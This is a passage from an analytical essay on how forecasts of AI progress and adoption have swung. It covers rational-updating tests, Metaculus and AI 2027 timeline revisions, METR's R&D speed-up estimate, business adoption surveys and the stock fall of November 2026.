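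A clearer case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In early 2026, the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts points out that, by the same estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the group had predicted. Test scores and data centres had kept much closer to the scenario. The group replied that the 17% is so low partly because it had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers when it wrote the scenario, which was still a mistake in the optimistic direction.

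Forecasters underestimated AI on tests with clear right answers and overestimated it on jobs full of exceptions and unclear instructions. Adjusting every forecast in the same direction would therefore make one of these two kinds of forecast worse.

### A test for excess movement

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a way to detect excessive swings in a forecast without knowing how far it should have moved. They reason that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

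Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event. Her uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when she is sure either way. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. If her beliefs are well calibrated, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

The proof takes two steps.

1. When her probability changes from *p* to *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). Subtract the second from the first and the result simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).
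2. A rational forecaster can't expect her next probability to be higher or lower than her present one, or she would change it now. So *p* − *q* is zero on average, and the whole expression is too.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the chance that both come up heads, which starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, and the movement is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty at the start.

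Now suppose a forecaster's probability goes 30%, 50%, 30%, 50%, 30%. Each of the four changes is 0.2, and its square is 0.04, so her movement is 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the four changes brought no net reduction in it.

She may have responded correctly to each piece of news, even though she looks like a person following the headlines. Suppose that at 30% the next piece of news was equally likely to move her to 50% or 10%, and that at 50% it was equally likely to move her to 70% or 30%. Each change was then correct, and she would follow this exact path one time in 16. The equality holds for the average over all possible paths, so its two sides can differ greatly on a single path.

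Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally, her total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, and simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.3. For a forecaster who starts at 30%, their formula gives about 2.48. Each move between 30% and 50% adds 0.04, so she would have to make about 62 such moves before her path alone was evidence against rational updating. If she updated monthly, that would take more than five years.

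In practice, researchers therefore pool many questions or many people and test whether the average difference between movement and fall in uncertainty is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise using this test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take 19 paths like hers.

They ran it on more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a large sports betting market, movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that ordinary Americans' expectations about their own pay moved about five times as much as they should have.

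Long-range AI forecasts may be especially prone to swings, because people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in market prices, where they assumed that news is weaker evidence about an event the further away the event is. Prices moved too much when the event was distant and too little when it was near. A new chatbot is weak evidence about the date of human-level AI but strong evidence about next year's test scores. If the same habits apply, forecasters should overreact when predicting the date and adjust too slowly when predicting the scores. The record above fits the prediction about test scores.

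Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't detect bias, since a forecaster who starts from a badly wrong picture but responds sensibly to evidence can pass. It can also mistake carelessness for overreaction. If a person's stated probability wobbles at random by about 5 points around her real belief, each update adds about 0.005 to the expected excess. Fifty updates add 0.25, as much movement as a question that starts at 50% should produce in total before it resolves. Such wobble is common. One forecaster, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, took back a view after looking at the numbers again and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

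Nobody appears to have run this test on AI forecasts. The data probably exist, since Metaculus has years of daily probabilities on yes-or-no AI questions with deadlines, and many of those questions are now settled.

### What a moving date can show

Most arguments about swings in AI forecasts concern a single date, such as the median year for AGI. The test doesn't work on a date alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a perfectly rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values, however erratic, because we can't tell whether a three-year change is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was.

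A forecast date can also move later without the forecaster changing her mind. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in any year that begins without it, her median date is always about 6.6 years away. At the start of 2025 it is August 2031, and a year later, if AGI has not arrived, it is August 2032. Newspapers could report that she had delayed her forecast by a year, though her view of the technology had not changed.

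The table below shows how the forecast changed on Metaculus's question about the first "general AI", which is stricter than its question about weakly general AI. The figures for 2025 come from Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the next two from copies of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February and 15 March, and the last from Metaculus. The right-hand column is a rough conversion that assumes forecasters gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hadn't already arrived.

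| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Implied chance by November 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 46% |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 35% |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 37% |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 39% |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 50% |

The forecast date swung dramatically, moving 28 months later and then 36 months earlier, but the underlying probabilities changed fairly little. Their squared changes add up to about 0.025, while a rational forecaster starting near 50% would expect a total of about 0.25 by the time the question is settled. The crowd's uncertainty hasn't fallen, but its forecasts have made only about a tenth of that expected movement. Daily figures would probably show more movement than these five readings. Even so, nothing here comes close to showing that the crowd was irrational.

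Some groups' forecasts hardly swung with the mood. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of 339 experts roughly once a month. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in the eighth round, the median expert expected AGI by 2050. That is 20 years later than the Metaculus forecast, though the panel was predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed, and experts can take a long time to agree. The panel has moved towards expecting larger effects, with the share who thought AI would most likely rank as the technology of the century rising from 38% in the first round to 53%.

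### Evidence or mood in 2025

The numbers can't settle the question, so the remaining approach is to ask what reasons people had for each shift and whether those reasons were new.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, collected the reasons forecasts moved to later dates in 2025. Some were new results. Companies had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, but the skill mostly didn't spread to tasks such as booking a flight, as many people had hoped it would. More than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models turned out to come from letting them think for longer, which costs money every time they are used, and companies couldn't keep multiplying the thinking time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also estimated that training models to reason might teach them only a millionth as much per unit of computing power as pretraining does.

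Other reasons were old. Wiblin lists the models' inability to learn on the job as people do, and AI companies' need for much more than programming. He says people had always had these worries and raised them more as opinion turned pessimistic. An argument that was equally good in January shouldn't change anyone's forecast in October. If old arguments become more persuasive without new evidence, the most likely cause is a change in mood.

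The technical record is also evidence against the shift. GPT-5 disappointed the public in August 2025 but was on trend, and on the Epoch AI index that Wiblin trusts most, AI had been improving two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before. A forecaster who ignored the commentary and extended the trend would not have added 28 months in 2025, though she might have added up to 12, like the forecaster with the 10% rule, because a year had passed.

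Greenblatt came closest to doing this. He took the year's progress on software tasks as evidence that fairly fast progress would last longer, though he saw no particular reason to expect it to speed up.

By July 2026, Wiblin had withdrawn much of the argument about thinking time, which was one of the new reasons. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that the cost of getting an AI system to complete a task stayed at about 3% of the cost of paying a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. The argument was reasonable in January, because nobody had yet made this comparison. Someone who moved her forecast later because of it was wrong, but the mood hadn't distorted her judgement.

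The swing back began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October and thought they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin found the general change of opinion odd because, as far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on learning on the job or the other supposed obstacles. More training and computing power had made the models reliable enough to use.

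This was real news about how useful AI was, and anyone who had thought the obstacles were fatal was right to change their mind. But the people whose views changed most in early 2026 were largely reversing changes they had made in late 2025. Wiblin thinks moods about AI have jumped around since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". He included himself, and said his January explanation of the pessimism was possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

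### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

The *AI 2027* team, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has left the best record of this kind because it wrote down both its dates and its reasons. The medians below are for AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
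| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's column shows no change of direction until 2025. From 2021 he moved his date earlier every time he changed it, by 29 years in all. A median tends to drift later when nothing happens, so such a long run of cuts suggests that he was moving too little each time. His explanation is that in 2021 he assumed people drawn to AI safety were inclined to expect AGI soon, so he discounted their views. That is a sensible precaution against hype, but in his case it seems to have led to a large error.

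Not every cut had a good reason. Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and can't remember exactly why, but he thinks it was at least partly because he spent time around people who expected earlier dates. Their opinions were evidence if they knew things he didn't, but if they had formed those opinions by talking to one another, he was counting the same evidence several times.

Kokotajlo's forecast date fell to 2027 around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was released. He had also just joined OpenAI, so he may have been reacting to what he saw inside the company. In February 2025 he moved the date to 2028, mainly because of an argument about the gap between passing tests and doing real work. He added that he probably found the argument convincing because events such as the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. That slowdown was real, but it ended in 2026.

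Several newspapers exaggerated the later swing by about a year because they compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a new median. *AI 2027* was set in the year its authors thought most likely, which wasn't their median. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, has 2027 as their most likely year and 2030 as their median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Most of the swing was real, since his median later moved to the end of 2030.

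Part of the change came from a new model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the project's old model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. They made this revision after thinking harder about the problem, not because of a change in mood. Within a year, the evidence had contradicted them on the size of that speedup.

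In April 2026 they moved the other way. Kokotajlo brought his date for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Most of his reasons were measurements. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so he cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. But he also lowered the time horizon at which he expects full automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, they reach one year about six months before they reach three. So roughly a third of the 18-month change rested on an impression, though an expert's impression after using a system is some evidence.

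By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had made their dates only slightly earlier and felt somewhat more confident, as they report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo was struck that three forecasting methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave him nearly the same answer. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because he chose the inputs to all three. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but that they may have leaned towards their existing views anyway.

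A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether its uncertainty should be expected to shrink over the next year. The project replied that it should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily grow. This is Augenblick and Rabin's principle, and few people who publish AI forecasts seem to hold themselves to it.

### The jump in November 2026

The August confidence lasted less than three months. On 5 November, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, METR published an estimate of how fast the company's internal models were improving. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that scores on a combined index of tests had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that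 by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

If the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. In August, even Kokotajlo's model forecast, the most aggressive from the AI Futures Project, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by predicting that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

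A big surprise justifies a big change in a forecast. If something happens that a forecaster gave less than a 4% chance, she should doubt her model, as the authors did. Several simple extrapolations of the new data gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The jump is better evidence that the August forecast was overconfident than that the November one was an overreaction.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the jump suggests, though. When METR recalculated the speed-up under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. METR called the 80% a guess. It also judged that faster growth in computing power couldn't account for the change, but removed the evidence for this from the public version. Outsiders who moved their dates by a year or more were trusting METR on the most important step. METR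 has a good record, and trusting it is reasonable, but readers who only partly trusted it had reason to move their dates by less.

Many others revised their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had done much to spread the pessimism of 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics who hadn't changed their views. By 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting in the defence press that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

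AI shares fell steeply the next day. Forecast dates moved earlier in November even as investors lost confidence, whereas they should have moved later if capability forecasts simply followed the general mood about AI. The forecasters' own mood was closer to alarm, and it came from a report about research speed rather than from the market.

The new forecast should be easy to score at the end of 2027. However, its authors assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development, and they are urging companies and governments to do so. If they succeed, it will be impossible to tell whether the date was right.

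## How disappointment affects forecasts of adoption

In August 2024 and again in September 2025, commentators read a small dip in American firms' use of AI as a sign of fading interest. Both times, later surveys showed use rising. Hopes about what AI would do for those firms have mostly been too high, because most firms still report little effect on productivity. A forecaster who is rightly disappointed with the results may therefore underestimate adoption.

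### Why use lags behind capability

Companies can't get much from a better AI model until they change the work around it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less, because people still had to review the extra code. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision.

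Suppose a software change takes 10 hours: 4 for writing, 3 for review, and 3 for testing and release. An AI agent halves the writing time, but reviewers now need 4 hours because the code is unfamiliar. The change then takes 9 hours, only a tenth less than before, even though the writing is twice as fast.

Checking an unreliable tool's work also takes time. Say a task takes an employee an hour, and she has to redo it herself whenever the AI gets it wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and she can check its work in 15 minutes, it saves her 33 minutes on average. If checking takes 45 minutes, it saves her 3 minutes. A firm may therefore have good reason not to use a capable model for work that is hard to check.

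Running a model is often cheap compared with wages, but fitting it into a company isn't. In ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a consultancy's study of large organisations, average spending on AI projects had reached $1.3 million. Rules also slow adoption, as in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration supervises software that counts as a medical device.

### The productivity J-curve

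Measured productivity can fall when firms adopt a powerful technology and rise only later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. It arises because statisticians count the hours people spend reorganising a firm but not the value of the better organisation that results.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each make one machine a year. In the first year, ten of them stop making machines and redesign the work around AI. The firm makes 90 machines with 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. By the third year, all 100 are making machines again, at 1.2 each, and measured productivity is 20% above its starting level. The first-year figure understates productivity because it leaves out the value of the redesign. The third-year figure slightly overstates it because some of the gain is a return on that earlier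 work.

The J-curve, in which output dips before it rises, is a good reason not to judge AI by its first year in a firm. However, a useless redesign can also reduce output in the first year, so the dip doesn't show that a rise will follow.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. It is unclear from these answers whether the firms are at the bottom of a J-curve or whether the gains they expect will keep being delayed.

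### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) build a general argument from such delays. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but gradually. They divide a technology's development into four stages: new methods, products, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster laboratory progress does little to speed up the last one.

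Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* compare AI to the electrification of factories. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways their makers didn't foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

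Interest in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. The surge puzzled its authors, who explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their view. Readers who were persuaded by the essay because of GPT-5 had confused capability with adoption.

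The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital may meet for months before buying a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

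The AI Futures Project also thinks its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. On this view, slow adoption by hospitals won't hold back AI companies that use AI to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system.

The evidence on AI companies has since moved towards the AI Futures Project's view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's pace of improvement was 1.9 times its earlier level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

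The figures for doctors and lawyers are weaker support, because someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but executives averaged only an hour and a half a week. AI could well spread quickly among individuals and AI companies while hospitals take decades to reorganise around it. The disagreement is then about whether fast adopters can transform the world before slow ones adapt, and counting users can't settle that.

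### Why an early straight line forecasts too little

Even a forecaster with no opinion about AI can underestimate its adoption by extending the early figures in a straight line. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published an equation in 1969 that shows why:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here *F* is the share of eventual users who have adopted a product, and dF/dt is how fast that share is growing. *p* is the rate at which people adopt it independently, perhaps because of an advertisement. *q* sets the influence of existing users, which grows as *F* does. The last factor, 1 − *F*, is the share who haven't adopted yet.

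Let *p* be 0.01 and *q* be 0.5, and measure time in years.

- When 5% have adopted, growth is (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05) × 0.95 = 0.033, or about 3.3 percentage points a year.
- When 30% have adopted, growth is (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.30) × 0.70 = 0.112, or about 11 points a year.

Growth peaks at about 13 percentage points a year, when just under half have adopted, and then slows as fewer people are left to adopt. The table compares this curve with a straight line drawn at 5%.

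| Years after reaching 5% | Bass curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 35% | 18% |
| 6 | 60% | 25% |
| 8 | 81% | 32% |

After two years, the straight-line forecast is only 3 percentage points too low, and a forecaster might not notice the error. After six years, it is 35 points too low. A forecaster who draws a new line in year 4, when adoption is growing by 12 points a year, overestimates adoption instead, predicting that it will reach 107% by year 10.

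*F* is a share of eventual users, and nobody knows early on how many there will be. A product that 5% of firms use may be near the start of its growth or close to its limit. The equation also assumes that nobody gives up the product. The equation is a good reason not to project early growth as a straight line, but it can't show that a particular technology will catch on.

### Two dips in the Census figures

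Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, the Economist article that tested Gartner's curve, reported that the share had fallen from 5.4% to 4.8% (5.1% in another version of the article) and that roughly the same share planned to use AI in the coming months. The table shows the main readings from before and after the article.

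| Period | Share of US firms using AI | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | Producing goods or services |
| August 2024 | About 5% | Producing goods or services |
| Mid-2025 | About 9% | Producing goods or services |
| Autumn 2025 | About 10% | Producing goods or services |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | Any business function |
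| Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Any business function |

Use therefore roughly doubled in a little over a year after The Economist's article. A straight line from September 2023 to August 2024 would have predicted between 6% and 7% for September 2025, well below the actual figure. The Bass curve in the example rises from 5% to 9% in a year, which is closer, but it was not fitted to these data. The straight-line forecast also depends heavily on which months are used. A line through the first five months alone, when use was rising fastest, would have predicted about 12%.

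Measured adoption jumped in November 2025 because the bureau changed its question. It had been asking about AI use in "producing goods or services", which could exclude a bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements. It now asked about use in any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, estimates that the change raised the measured rate from about 10% to about 18%. If the two series are joined without accounting for this, adoption appears to almost double within weeks.

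Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which plots the bureau's data, shows that use rose by 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months on the new question. That is about 8 points a year, compared with about 4 in the year to September 2025. The new question is broader, which must explain part of the difference, but growth was not slowing.

The second false alarm came in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Use among firms with at least 250 employees had dipped from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The survey question had been reworded by then, and on the new version the share of these firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Because the wording changed,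 we can't say exactly how long the dip lasted, but it clearly wasn't the start of a long decline.

Later figures may not be comparable either. Since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", because an executive order renamed AI. The bureau explains on the form that this used to be called artificial intelligence, but the new wording may still change some owners' answers.

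### The report that 95% of projects showed no return

In August 2025, MIT's NANDA initiative, which works on networks of AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide*. The report became famous for the claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Estrada (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profits.

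The sample was small for such a broad figure. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. None of these was a random sample of companies. Fortune described 150 interviews, which made the research sound more thorough than it was.

The 95% also depends on what counts as success and what it is a percentage of. For AI tools built for a particular task, the report gave these figures:

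1. 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool.
2. 20% had run a pilot.
3. 5% had successfully put one into use, meaning that users or executives reported an effect on productivity or profit that was both marked and lasting.

One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Most of the "95%" had never tried such a tool, so it is misleading to call them all failures. The researchers also looked for returns about six months after a pilot, when, if the J-curve is right, even a good project may have no returns to show.

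General chatbots did much better, and about 40% of organisations had put one into use. The Law Gazette cited a corporate lawyer in the report who preferred a $20-a-month consumer AI product to her organisation's $50,000 contract-analysis tool. Her employer's project was a disappointment, but she was still using AI. Critics also noted that the report recommended systems that learn and remember, which are close to what NANDA works on.

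The day after Fortune's article, the Nasdaq fell by about 1.5%, and shares in the AI software company Palantir fell by more than 9%. Many reporters blamed the MIT report. But Sam Altman had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve. The report probably made investors more nervous, though nobody can say how much.

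The complaint about poor returns was reasonable, since only one in four projects in ISG's study was achieving the expected return on growth. But the share of projects in full production had doubled in a year, to 31%. Companies were expanding their use of AI despite their disappointment, so poor returns were a bad guide to whether adoption would continue.

### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

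Gartner (2025) predicted in June that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Gartner thought that many of these projects were experiments driven by hype, and that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents sold real ones. The others were renaming chatbots and older automation software as agents.

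The announcement didn't explain how Gartner had arrived at 40%. Its only survey was a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested conservatively. These figures show that organisations were investing, but they give no information about cancellations. The forecast is also hard to score, because Gartner didn't say what counts as a project or who will count them.

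Adoption can grow rapidly even when the cancellation rate is high. If companies started 100 agent projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027, and cancelled 40% of the total by the end of 2027, they would still have 420 running, more than four times as many as they started in 2025. A 40% rate is also hard to judge without a comparable rate for ordinary software projects, and companies that run cheap experiments should expect to drop many of them.

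Gartner expected the use of agents to grow despite its cancellation forecast, which on its own can sound like a prediction of a bust. In the same announcement, it predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. In August 2025, while others were disappointed by GPT-5, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include agents built for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%.

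In a later survey by Gartner (2025), 81% of marketing-technology leaders were testing or using AI agents. Of those, 45% said that agents from outside suppliers fell short of the promised business performance, but 89% still expected significant benefits from their own projects.

### METR's trials with programmers

Users can also be too optimistic, even about work they have just finished. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

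The trial was strong evidence against relying on programmers' impressions but much weaker evidence about adoption, since people who feel faster will probably keep using a tool whether or not it helps. The programmers in the trial also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the time taken by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group, and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

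METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

Holding back tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five and does nothing for the others, saving 25% overall. If she withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven would take 70 hours by hand and 60 with AI, so the trial would show a saving of only 14%.

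Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the one that the first trial exposed. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

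A newer design gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. This difference shows that a trial of early 2025 tools is a poor basis for forecasting what people will gain from later ones. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI.

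### Who has been more wrong about adoption

Pessimists have been more wrong about how many people and firms would use AI, and optimists about how soon it would change firms' results. S&P Global (2025) found that 60% of organisations investing in AI had put generative AI into use by late 2024, more than its ambitious forecasts of a year earlier. By November 2025, about 41% of individuals in an American survey used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out.

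Estimates of the share of firms using AI depend on which firms are surveyed and how they are weighted. The Census Bureau's figure of about a quarter counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in four countries put the share at 69%. Use was still rising in the October 2026 survey, even as investors grew more doubtful about AI companies' profits.

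Firms have predicted their own AI use fairly well over short periods. In early 2024 they expected 6.6% to be using AI by early autumn, according to Fortune (2024), and the actual figure was probably around 6%. At the start of 2025 about 9% planned to use it within six months, which the Federal Reserve (2026) found was about right. The next forecast may have been slightly high, since firms expected use to reach 22% by mid-2026 and it was still between 17% and 20% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These plans are a better guide than commentary about hype, but they cover only the next six months.

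The optimists were wrong about jobs as well as profits. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of American firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

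## Whether money for AI safety rises and falls with the AI boom

Spending on AI safety grew quickly while AI shares were rising, but the largest funder says it gave more because it had come to think powerful AI might be close. Share prices will probably matter more from now on, because some of the biggest prospective donors hold their wealth in Anthropic or OpenAI. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, but there is almost no evidence yet of how this has affected grants.

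### The share fall of November 2026

The selling began in early October, when several companies that build or rent out data centres delayed or cancelled plans to list their shares. According to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, it spread to chipmakers and then to the big cloud companies. The Nasdaq was up 18.7% for the year at its October high, but by 20 November it was down about 2% for the year, about 17% below that high. More than half of that fall came in the last week, when the index lost 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, puts the loss in market value that week at over $4 trillion.

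Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in the same week. It priced them at $83 and raised about $93.5 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026) and closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

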